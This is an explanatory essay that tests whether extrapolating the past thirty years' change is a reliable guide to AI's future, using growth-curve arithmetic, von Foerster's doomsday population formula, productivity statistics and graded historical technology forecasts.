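# Is "look how much changed in the last thirty years" a reliable guide to the future of AI?

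## The argument from past change, and four ways to extend it

A look-back argument is a prediction of how much will change in a coming period based on how much changed in a past one. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the argument is usually that the last thirty years brought the web, the smartphone and computer programs that hold a conversation, so the next thirty will bring at least as much change, and AI will become far more capable than it is today. Earlier forecasters reasoned the same way about aircraft speeds and world population, and enough of their target dates have passed to show how well the reasoning works.

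The *window* is the stretch of past years from which a forecaster takes the rate of change. The *horizon* is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. In *trend extrapolation*, the most explicit form of the argument, the forecaster extends a measured series forward by a stated rule, such as constant yearly growth. For AI, the series usually measures *capability*, meaning what a system can do when someone tests it. The test is often a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A forecast can be right about capability and still be badly wrong about how many people use AI or what it does to the economy.

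### The argument in its users' terms

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a long essay on his blog Wait But Why, sets out a widely read version of the argument. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, includes it among the core readings it narrates. Urban accepts the past as a guide but thinks people extrapolate from it too timidly. They expect the next thirty years to bring as much change as the last thirty, even though change is speeding up. It is "most intuitive for us to think linearly," he writes, "when we should be thinking exponentially." In his view, a forecaster who started from today's rate of progress instead of the thirty-year average would do better, but would still predict too little change because the rate keeps rising.

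His evidence is a thought experiment. Someone fetched from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock. To shock someone as much, the man from 1750 would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, and that hunter-gatherer would have to fetch someone from more than 100,000 years earlier still. Wait But Why calls each interval a "Die Progress Unit" and connects the shrinking of these intervals to futurist Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

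Steve Newman reviews AI's own history in 25-year steps in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on his blog Second Thoughts. In 1950 computers ran on vacuum tubes and could not play a decent game of checkers. By 1975 rule-based programs showed some skill in narrow areas of medical diagnosis, though nobody used them in practice. By 2000 IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion and speech recognition was becoming practical. In 2025 AI systems converse on any subject and are overtaking elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions. Newman suggests that the change from 1975 to 2025 makes it hard to maintain that another fifty years will not produce science-fiction-grade AI. However, he thinks people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years, and some of his readers take him for a sceptic.

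Others reason from graphs. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a graph that combines scores on more than forty benchmarks, and he expects systems to improve much faster than most people think. Sevilla and Edelman, of the research group Epoch AI, conclude from current trends that the default expectation for the next fifteen years "should be wild".

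### Four steps

Anyone who makes this argument judges how much changed, chooses a time period, chooses a rule for projecting the change into the future, and applies a conclusion about change in general to AI.

Urban and Newman are both weakest at judging how much has changed. Urban measures it by how shocked an imaginary visitor would be. Newman lists feats, but there is no scale for comparing the move from bad checkers to narrow medical diagnosis with the move from Deep Blue to erudite conversation, so even someone who agrees with every item has no number to extend. A commenter on Second Thoughts raised the related objection that although computer chess taught people a lot about chess, it is unclear how much it taught them about human intelligence. Clark's graph does supply numbers, but relying on them means trusting that the benchmarks behind it track something that matters.

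How far back to look is mostly a matter of taste. Urban's critique takes thirty years as the natural span, and Newman uses fifty. New Start, a British magazine, offers a "Law of Double Lookback", under which anyone thinking fifty years ahead should look back a hundred. This rule is at least explicit, but following it doesn't establish that the process behind a trend stayed the same for the whole hundred years, which the argument depends on.

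The step from technology in general to AI is easy to miss. Electric light, aircraft and telephones were much of what astonished the man from 1750, and the pace at which they arrived is weak evidence of how fast AI improves. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, Urban made the connection by calling AI the main driver of exponential change, which is a further claim that needs its own support.

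A forecaster can also use comparable cases instead of a curve. She might collect technologies that improved steadily for thirty years and count how many kept improving for thirty more. Her collection is the *reference class*, and the share that kept improving is the *base rate*. Newman does something like this informally when he recalls that the techniques behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, reached their limits many times and that the industry always found a way around them. Comparing with the aircraft speed record gives a more pessimistic answer, so the choice of class can determine the result in advance.

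Anyone can grade the forecasts once their dates have passed. The *hit rate* is the share of judgeable forecasts that came true, so twelve out of twenty is 60 percent. A high hit rate alone proves little, because a forecaster can get one by predicting only safe things. If forecasters state probabilities, their *calibration* is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about eight in ten of them happen.

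### One index, four growth rules

Suppose an index of progress rose from 1 to 8 over the last thirty years. The table extends it by four different rules, where t is the number of years since the start of that period.

| Growth rule | Equation | Year 0 | Year 15 | Year 30 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 7t/30 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 | 15 |
| Exponential | 8^(t/30) | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 10 | 10 / (1 + 9 × 36^(−t/30)) | 1 | 4.0 | 8 | 9.9 |
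| Hyperbolic | 240 / (240 − 7t) | 1 | 1.8 | 8 | no value; infinite at about year 34 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so the index gains another 7 over the next thirty years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. Here the index doubles every ten years, or three times in each thirty-year window. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out much like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Here the first three take about 17.1, 8.6 and 4.3 years, which together fill the first thirty-year window, and the infinitely many doublings that follow all fit into the next 4.3 years.

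All four curves pass through 1 and 8, so we can't tell from those two readings which one is right. A reading from year 15 would help, but the linear curve and the S-curve differ by only half a point there, and a modest measurement error would hide the difference.

If growth is exponential, Urban is right that both ways of projecting a straight line give forecasts that are too low. On this index, someone who expects the next thirty years to add as much as the last thirty forecasts 15. Someone who projects the exponential curve's rate at the end of the window, about 0.55 points a year, forecasts about 25. The curve reaches 64. If growth follows the S-curve instead, even 15 is too high. Gapminder's *The Straight Line Instinct* also warns against straight lines, but unlike Urban's, its example is of growth that slows, as a child's does after the first six months.

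Urban's figures accelerate faster than the exponential rule he recommends. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, and fixed amounts of progress arrive at intervals that shrink slowly. His intervals fall from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to 265, which is far too steep for any single exponential. Taken literally, the figures are closer to the hyperbolic rule. Newman likewise describes world economic output over two millennia as "hyper-exponential", meaning that the percentage rate of growth has itself risen. The reader who doubted his chess examples replied that on a logarithmic scale the record looks like a few exponential pieces joined together, and that since 1950 it looks like one plain exponential. Both kinds of growth eventually pass any given level, but hyperbolic growth passes all of them before a particular date.

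The forum post *The people who predicted exponential/escalating advancement in AI were always right* conflates these. It argues that because AI gets smarter faster every year, only a finite number of years remain before it becomes too smart. But a linear trend also reaches any given level in a finite number of years. With acceleration, AI would reach that level sooner, and with a ceiling below that level, it would never reach it.

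The argument that growth must flatten somewhere also settles little, because the result depends on where it flattens. With a ceiling of 100 instead of 10, the same index reaches about 43 in year 60. With a ceiling of 1,000 it reaches about 61, hardly distinguishable from the exponential. In a dispute on the forum LessWrong, *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one side held that a growth model without an end is inadequate, and the other that nobody should build in an end they have no basis for locating. I think both sides have a point, since the numbers above show that guessing at a ceiling can distort a forecast as much as leaving it out.

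Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in various countries would level off, but they kept falling. Alexander would prefer that forecasters study the process itself, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. When that isn't possible, he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so his default estimate is that it will last seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that the trend breaks within two.

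That 22 percent comes from a formula. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it survives another s years is T/(T + s). A seven-year trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of lasting two more years, and an even chance of lasting seven more. The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, which is doubtful for a trend that people single out because it has just become spectacular.

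### A hyperbolic forecast for 2026

The hyperbolic rule has had a real trial. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in the journal *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years:

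N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The curve was based on the idea that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with hazards and produces more. Growth per person therefore rises with population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes this as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k) with k close to 1. Total growth is then roughly proportional to the square of the population, whereas ordinary exponential growth is proportional to the population itself.

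Each doubling therefore takes about half of the time left. World population was doubling about every thirty years in 1960. Under the formula, it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

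This was a cautious extrapolation by the usual standards. The data covered almost two millennia, and the forecast extended only 66 years beyond them, a few percent of that span. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimate seemed to be converging.

The growth rate of world population instead peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and then fell. Shendruk notes that the birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. The formula gave a population of more than 25 billion by 2020, according to a report in *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026); the population today is a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (*Scientists predicted doomsday for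 November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

That is fair about the equation but less fair to its authors, who wrote that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate roughly in half and called for some mechanism to do it. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster meant the forecast tongue in cheek, to prompt action and to show that past data mislead when the system can regulate itself.

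Still, the formula did well for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and by Willms's account the population was ahead of the formula even in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The public health expert Harold Dorn had predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. It did fail, but about thirty years later than he expected. The growth rate began to fall during those thirty years, but anyone checking the population total would have judged the formula a success.

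In 1960, critics could already argue that the curve had to fail before its predicted date, because a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. But they could not tell from this when it would fail, or that smaller families would be the cause.

The close fit also did not pin down the date as firmly as the margin of five and a half years suggested, because that margin does not cover the possibility that the chosen rule was wrong. On the web page *End of the world in 2026?*, a small change to the exponent in an interactive version of the equation moves doomsday to around 2100 and still gives a reasonable-looking match. The result also depends on the period studied. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, goes back to 10,000 BC and finds roughly exponential growth at first, with hyperbolic growth beginning only around 1700.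 The economist Javier Birchenall, in a comment that Slashdot quotes, calls the failed equation a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

The feedback that von Foerster described, in which more people produced more inventions and those inventions made room for more people, may nonetheless have been real while it lasted. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that it stopped when extra wealth no longer led to extra people and therefore extra researchers. On his account, AI could restart it if money can buy machines that do research. Finding out whether it can requires evidence about AI, which a curve fitted to historical population data does not provide.

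## Whether the last thirty years changed more than earlier ones

Urban's claim that change keeps accelerating fits poorly with the American record. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has assembled many of the relevant measurements, and most show the fastest change before 1970. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016) calls growth since then "simultaneously dazzling and disappointing" because it was dazzling in computing and communication but disappointing in almost everything else.

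### Homes, travel and lifespans

In 1870 an American family carried in its water and fuel by hand, scrubbed clothes on a board and used an outhouse. A century later, running water, sewer pipes, central heating, refrigerators and washing machines had removed most of that work. Gordon traces the change to a cluster of inventions in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. The household changes of the last thirty years are narrower. Someone from 1996 would be amazed by a smartphone but could use almost everything in a 2026 kitchen or bathroom.

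Offices changed later than homes. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, Gordon (2016) contrasts the office of 1970, where clerks retyped documents on electric typewriters, with that of 2000, where everyone had a computer connected to the web. He adds that offices hardly changed between 2005 and 2015. His comparison ends before offices began using language models.

*Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) describes the jump in travel from horses and sailing ships in 1820 to the Boeing 707 in 1958 as a change that can happen only once. Today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the 707, so the last thirty years changed little by that measure. Ticket prices or passenger numbers would give a different answer.

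Life expectancy kept rising, but more slowly. The table converts Gordon's figures, and his estimate for the century after 1870, into years gained per thirty years.

| Period | US life expectancy at birth | Gain per thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1970 | 45 to 72 | 8.1 years |
| 1961–1980 | 70.3 to 73.6 | 5.2 years |
| 1980–2000 | 73.6 to 76.6 | 4.5 years |
| 2000–2015 | 76.6 to 78.7 | 4.2 years |

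A halt in medical progress cannot explain the American slowdown, because life expectancy in Japan rose from 68.3 to 83.8 years between 1961 and 2015, an average of 8.6 years per three decades. Gordon attributes part of the slowdown to a widening gap between rich and poor. Progress over the same thirty years can therefore look fast or slow depending on the country.

### Productivity by period

Productivity is a broader measure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an index of output divided by an index of labour and capital combined, so its growth is the output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6 percent, combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, and TFP grew 0.8 percent (figures are rounded).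 Economists often treat TFP as the best available sign of technical progress, although it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources between industries.

Gordon gives these growth rates for output per hour. The last column shows what each would add up to over thirty years.

| Period | Growth per year | Rise over thirty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 56% |
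| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 130% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 62% |

Schooling and extra capital per worker contributed about the same amount in all three periods, so the difference comes from total factor productivity (TFP), which grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the other two. An article reposted on the blog Daily Quiddity (2016) gives Gordon's TFP growth rates as 1.89 percent a year for 1920–70 and 0.57 percent for 1970–94, with growth rebounding in the following decade. Growth of 1.89 percent a year raises TFP by 75 percent over thirty years. The 0.9 percent rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for 1987–2025 raises it by 31 percent over the same length of time. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different parts of the economy.

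The economic historian Crafts (2016) reviewed the book's main claims and agrees that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but he doubts Gordon's explanation that the Second World War set off a great leap forward. Gordon's *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* had already suggested in the late 1990s that slow growth might be normal and that economists should be explaining the fast decades between the First World War and the early 1970s.

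These figures can be used to test how well past growth predicts future growth. Someone in 1920 who extended the previous thirty years' growth rate to 1970 would have expected output per hour to double, but it quadrupled. Someone in 1970 who extended the previous fifty years' rate to 2014 would have expected it to multiply by 3.4, but it only doubled. Both would have had decades of data and still missed a change of pace that was about to begin or had just begun.

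Gordon uses similar arithmetic against a forecast by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thinks technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it has since the American Civil War. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years multiplies productivity by about twenty. Achieving the same increase in fifty years would take growth of about 6 percent a year, more than twice the best rate in the table. Growth that fast could still happen, but extrapolating from the American record would not predict it.

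### Free goods and late payoffs

These figures may understate recent change, because output statistics mostly count what people pay for and many digital services are free. MIT Work of the Future's *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* says the information and services on an ordinary smartphone compare favourably with those available to a billionaire in the 1990s, yet measured productivity growth fell by half after 2005.

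Productivity growth fell by 1.45 percentage points, from 2.38 percent a year in 1996–2006 to 0.93 percent in 2006–16. Gordon cites a survey by the economist Chad Syverson of estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Most estimates of this surplus for free internet services and new devices would offset less than 0.1 points of the fall. The largest plausible estimate would offset 0.6 points, which leaves more than half the fall unexplained.

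The statistics also left out much of the value of earlier inventions, such as electric light and clean water. Crafts put a value on falling mortality and added it to national income. By Gordon's account, this tripled the growth of income per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50. Gordon has no comparable total for the other unmeasured benefits, but the adjustment for mortality alone is far larger than any estimate for the internet. Counting free goods in every period would probably favor the earlier decades even more.

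The objection that new technologies raise productivity only after a long delay is harder to answer. Paul David, an economic historian, used the electric motor to show how long the delay can be for a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. Motors were driving factory machines by the early 1880s, but the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that they supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive power in American factories in 1900. Steam-powered factories were long buildings arranged around one engine and a central drive shaft. Replacing the engine with a large motor saved little, and the big gains came when owners rebuilt factories to suit electric power. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge to the years after the First World War, almost forty years after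 the first motors.

Syverson, Daniel Rock and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson call a similar delay the *productivity J-curve*. Syverson explains it in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). When a company pays staff to redesign its work around a new technology, accountants record the wages as a cost but do not record the better organisation as an investment, so measured productivity dips. Later the company produces more with the help of this uncounted asset, and measured productivity growth is too high.

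Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, corrected American total factor productivity (TFP) for such hidden investment. Their corrected level was 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The wider gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, so hidden investment explains some of the slowdown but not most of it.

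The delay also makes it hard to decide which period to credit for a gain. If inventions of the 1880s produced the gains in factories of the 1920s, then productivity growth over thirty years is a poor measure of how much people invented in that time. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Brynjolfsson says electricity took about thirty years to deliver its full benefits. He expects AI to take much less time because using it requires no special hardware or skills.

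### The figures for 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff had begun and the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the earlier average of 1.4 percent (quoted in Marginal Revolution 2026, *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*). A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth in private business at 2.2 percent for 2025, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

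*US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that productivity grew faster in the latest quarter, the third of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and productivity rose 2.4 percent over the whole year.

Whether this amounts to a new era depends on the measure. Abdelrahman and Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a statistical model to sort the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP). This may mean that workers have more equipment and software, while the economy has become only slightly better at using its labour and capital. But the model's signals were also mixed when the data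 were cut off at 1997, even though the 1990s boom had already started.

AI may not be the main cause of the recent improvement in productivity growth. Syverson finds in his Economic Innovation Group essay that labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to 2.2 percent from mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. AI could have started contributing since then.

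Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that private nonfarm business productivity growth will average over 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029 (Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*). Growth averaged 2.2 percent from 2019 to 2025, so he needs only about 1.2 percent a year for the rest of the decade. He could win comfortably even if the decade's growth falls short of the 1920–70 pace.

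Gordon's own forecasts of productivity growth from past rates have been both too high and too low. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, he used the previous 7, 20 and 116 years to forecast growth of 2.05 percent a year for private business from 2007 to 2027. The average to 2025 was about 1.7 percent. He later forecast 1.20 percent a year for the whole economy from 2015 to 2040, which so far looks too low. He had left out 1994–2004 because he thought such a decade was unlikely to recur, and this lowered his starting rate from about 1.6 to 1.38 percent. He then subtracted a little for slower progress in education.

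Averages of past productivity growth over longer periods predict future growth better, but the errors remain large. The Economic Policy Institute's table *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* compares past averages with growth over the following five years. For business labour productivity, the average error was 1.25 percentage points with a one-year window, 0.87 with ten years and 0.76 with forty. Even the last of these is large for a rate that has mostly stayed between 1 and 3 percent.

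### More researchers for the same progress

Even a perfectly steady rate can depend on something that has to keep growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the amount of growth per researcher. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Their density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At that lower productivity, a staff the size of the one in the early 1970s would have taken about 36 years to double chip density once.

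Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered a draft of the paper. At that rate, each two-year doubling takes about 15 percent more research than the one before. If the industry stopped adding researchers and each doubling still became 15 percent harder, the next doublings would take 2 years, 2.3 years, 2.6 years and so on. Thirty years would include eight doublings instead of fifteen, so chips would improve about 250-fold instead of 33,000-fold. A graph of past density would not reveal the coming slowdown, because it would show exponential growth up to the day the hiring stopped.

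Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. According to the blog Nintil, their method measures how much effort it takes to maintain progress, not whether progress has slowed. The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, each researcher achieved far more than before, because the latest doubling added about as many as all the earlier ones together. But forecasting the next doubling requires the percentage measure and a forecast of research effort.

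Over the last thirty years, airliners got no faster while chips improved thousands of times over. A forecaster who has only a general impression that a great deal changed can't tell from it how fast either one improved, or how fast AI is improving. Even a forecaster who has measured AI's own rate of progress needs reasons to expect that the computing power, money and research effort behind it will keep growing.

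## Forecasts for 2000 and 2020, graded by field

The contrast between airliners and chips also appears in forecasts published decades in advance. Judges who reviewed lists of technologies predicted for 2000 and 2020 found that most of the forecasts about computing and communication had come true. Forecasts about other fields had done worse, in some cases much worse.

### A hundred innovations for 2000

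Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND in the 1950s, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the century ended. The economist John Kay writes in *The future is not what it used to be* that the Hudson forecasters drew on historic trends in innovation. In effect, they made a look-back argument with a hundred separate conclusions about the next thirty-three years.

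Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assembled eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list. Working independently, they gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

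Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) covers forecasts in nine fields, including aerospace, materials, health and defence, according to an abstract on Nokia's website. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field.

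The four highest-graded forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers everywhere, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four lowest-graded were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. Kay adds fax machines and pagers to the successes. The failures he lists include personal flying platforms, undersea colonies, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities.

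Albright's pass mark was strict. If seven judges marked a forecast "Okay" and the eighth marked it "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Only a "Bingo" from another judge could offset that vote, and a judge would be unlikely to give "Bingo" to a prediction that was correct but obvious. But a more direct grading gave a similar result. Andy Hines, who runs the graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, went through the hundred forecasts himself and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent were close. He already knew the panel's result, so his count is not fully independent.

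Other long lists of forecasts have been about as inaccurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions by Americans from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change.

Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their hit rate of about 45 percent justified. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found arguing for the "great likelihood" of each of the hundred innovations on their main list, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. As evidence, he cites their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called "even money bets,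 give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so everything on the main list should have been more than 83 percent likely. He also considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" meant something like 65 to 90 percent, but their hit rate was below that range too.

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment and contribute, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for similar sustained trends in the technologies an innovation depends on.

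This is plausible, but Albright knew which trends had lasted. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, and the giant supersonic jets that Kahn and Wiener expected did not take over long-distance travel. A forecaster in 1967 who followed Albright's advice would still have needed a way to tell which of the two trends would last.

Kay argues more broadly that anyone who in 1966 had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. The projection would have fallen short only in electronics. He thinks people exaggerate how fast the world as a whole is changing because of this one extraordinary sector. Kay gives examples rather than scores, but his claim fits the American productivity record.

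The forecasts were most accurate in computing, even though, according to Kay, a projection in that field would have been too low. Grading a list of things predicted to exist by 2000 cannot detect that kind of error. If computers improve twice as fast as a forecaster expects, everything she predicted still exists by 2000, and she gets full marks. The 80 percent score shows that Kahn and Wiener were right about the direction of computing, but it is only weak evidence that they were right about the speed. Kay says they pictured people using terminals connected to a huge central computer. They did not foresee miniaturisation, or processing so cheap that people would own computers themselves.

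### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), both at the US Army Research Laboratory, graded a later set of forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, the output of an Army planning project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, mostly about ground warfare.

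Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and simplified the rest. Where a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they graded the claim that it would be available by 2020. This made grading possible but removed the forecasters' doubts, so the results can't be used to measure calibration.

Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the Army, rated the statements in their own fields of expertise. Each statement received at least four ratings, and there were 637 in all. A statement was entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, one of these conditions held by 2020:

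- engineers had built a complete system and qualified it through tests
- a company was offering the technology for sale
- somebody was using it in operations, even experimentally

Assessors could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-true statement. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to clear published evidence.

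The mean score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Kott and Perconti call the mean broadly consistent with the two other sets of graded forecasts they cite that have horizons of more than twenty years. One is Albright's, but only its score for computers and communication is close to 0.76. In the other, 13 of 18 predictions made in 1981 about mental health care proved right by 2011. Nine of those predictions were that something would happen and nine were that something would not, so coin tosses would have got about nine right.

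The paper came out in 2018, so the assessors graded the forecasts before their 2020 target date. They could have counted a forecast as a miss even though the technology became ready in 2019. O'Hanlon's forecast that laser weapons would not be available could have gone from right to wrong by 2020. The effect on the average is probably small, because most of the forecast period had passed.

The scores by category were as follows.

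| Category | Group | Mean score | A forecast from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 0.95 | Palm-sized drones relay pictures to front-line troops |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 0.94 | Viruses reach and destroy remote computers through a network |
| Command and control | Information | 0.81 | A commander sees every enemy platform on a screen |
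| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 | Mortar rounds are precision-guided |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 | Uniforms protect against chemical and biological agents |
| Platforms | Physical | 0.66 | A hydrogen fuel cell powers a vehicle |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | Physical | 0.50 | An electromagnetic gun operates on an aircraft |

The 38 information forecasts scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 physical ones scored 0.65. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti counted every forecast with a score of 0.5 or more as valid. By that standard, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were valid. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (P = 0.0044). When they counted only scores above 0.5, 32 of 38 and 27 of 43 were valid, and P rose to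 0.035.

These P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats each statement as a separate trial, but many of the command-and-control statements describe parts of a single battlefield network that shows everyone the same picture. If that network arrived, nearly all of those statements came true together.

The low score for weapons fired at visible targets also reflects contradictory forecasts. O'Hanlon predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on vehicles or aircraft, while Peters predicted both on aircraft. At least two of the category's nine statements therefore had to be wrong whatever happened. Protection has just three statements, so its score of 0.67 means little.

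The boundary between the groups is blurred too. Guided mortar rounds and automatic target recognition are in the physical group, though both depend heavily on electronics. High-power microwave weapons are in the information group, under electronic warfare. Moving a few such statements could widen or narrow the gap. Still, the gap is unlikely to result only from how the statements were sorted, since Albright's judges found the same pattern in a list three decades older.

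The overall score may also be high because the Army planned some of these technologies, paid for many of them and employed all the assessors. When an organisation can fund what it predicts, its forecast is partly a plan, and a high hit rate then shows that the plan went ahead. The criterion was also generous, because a single tested system anywhere in the developed world was enough for a forecast to count as correct.

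### Right about the event, wrong about the year

The score of 0.76 is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those eleven or more years ahead did.

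Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1995 prediction that a device would appear in 2020 has a horizon of 25 years and a margin of 7.5 years, so the device would have to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A device that appeared in 2005 would fail this test as too early, but Kott and Perconti would give the prediction full marks because the device existed by 2020. A device that appeared in 2024 would pass Fye and colleagues' test and fail Kott and Perconti's.

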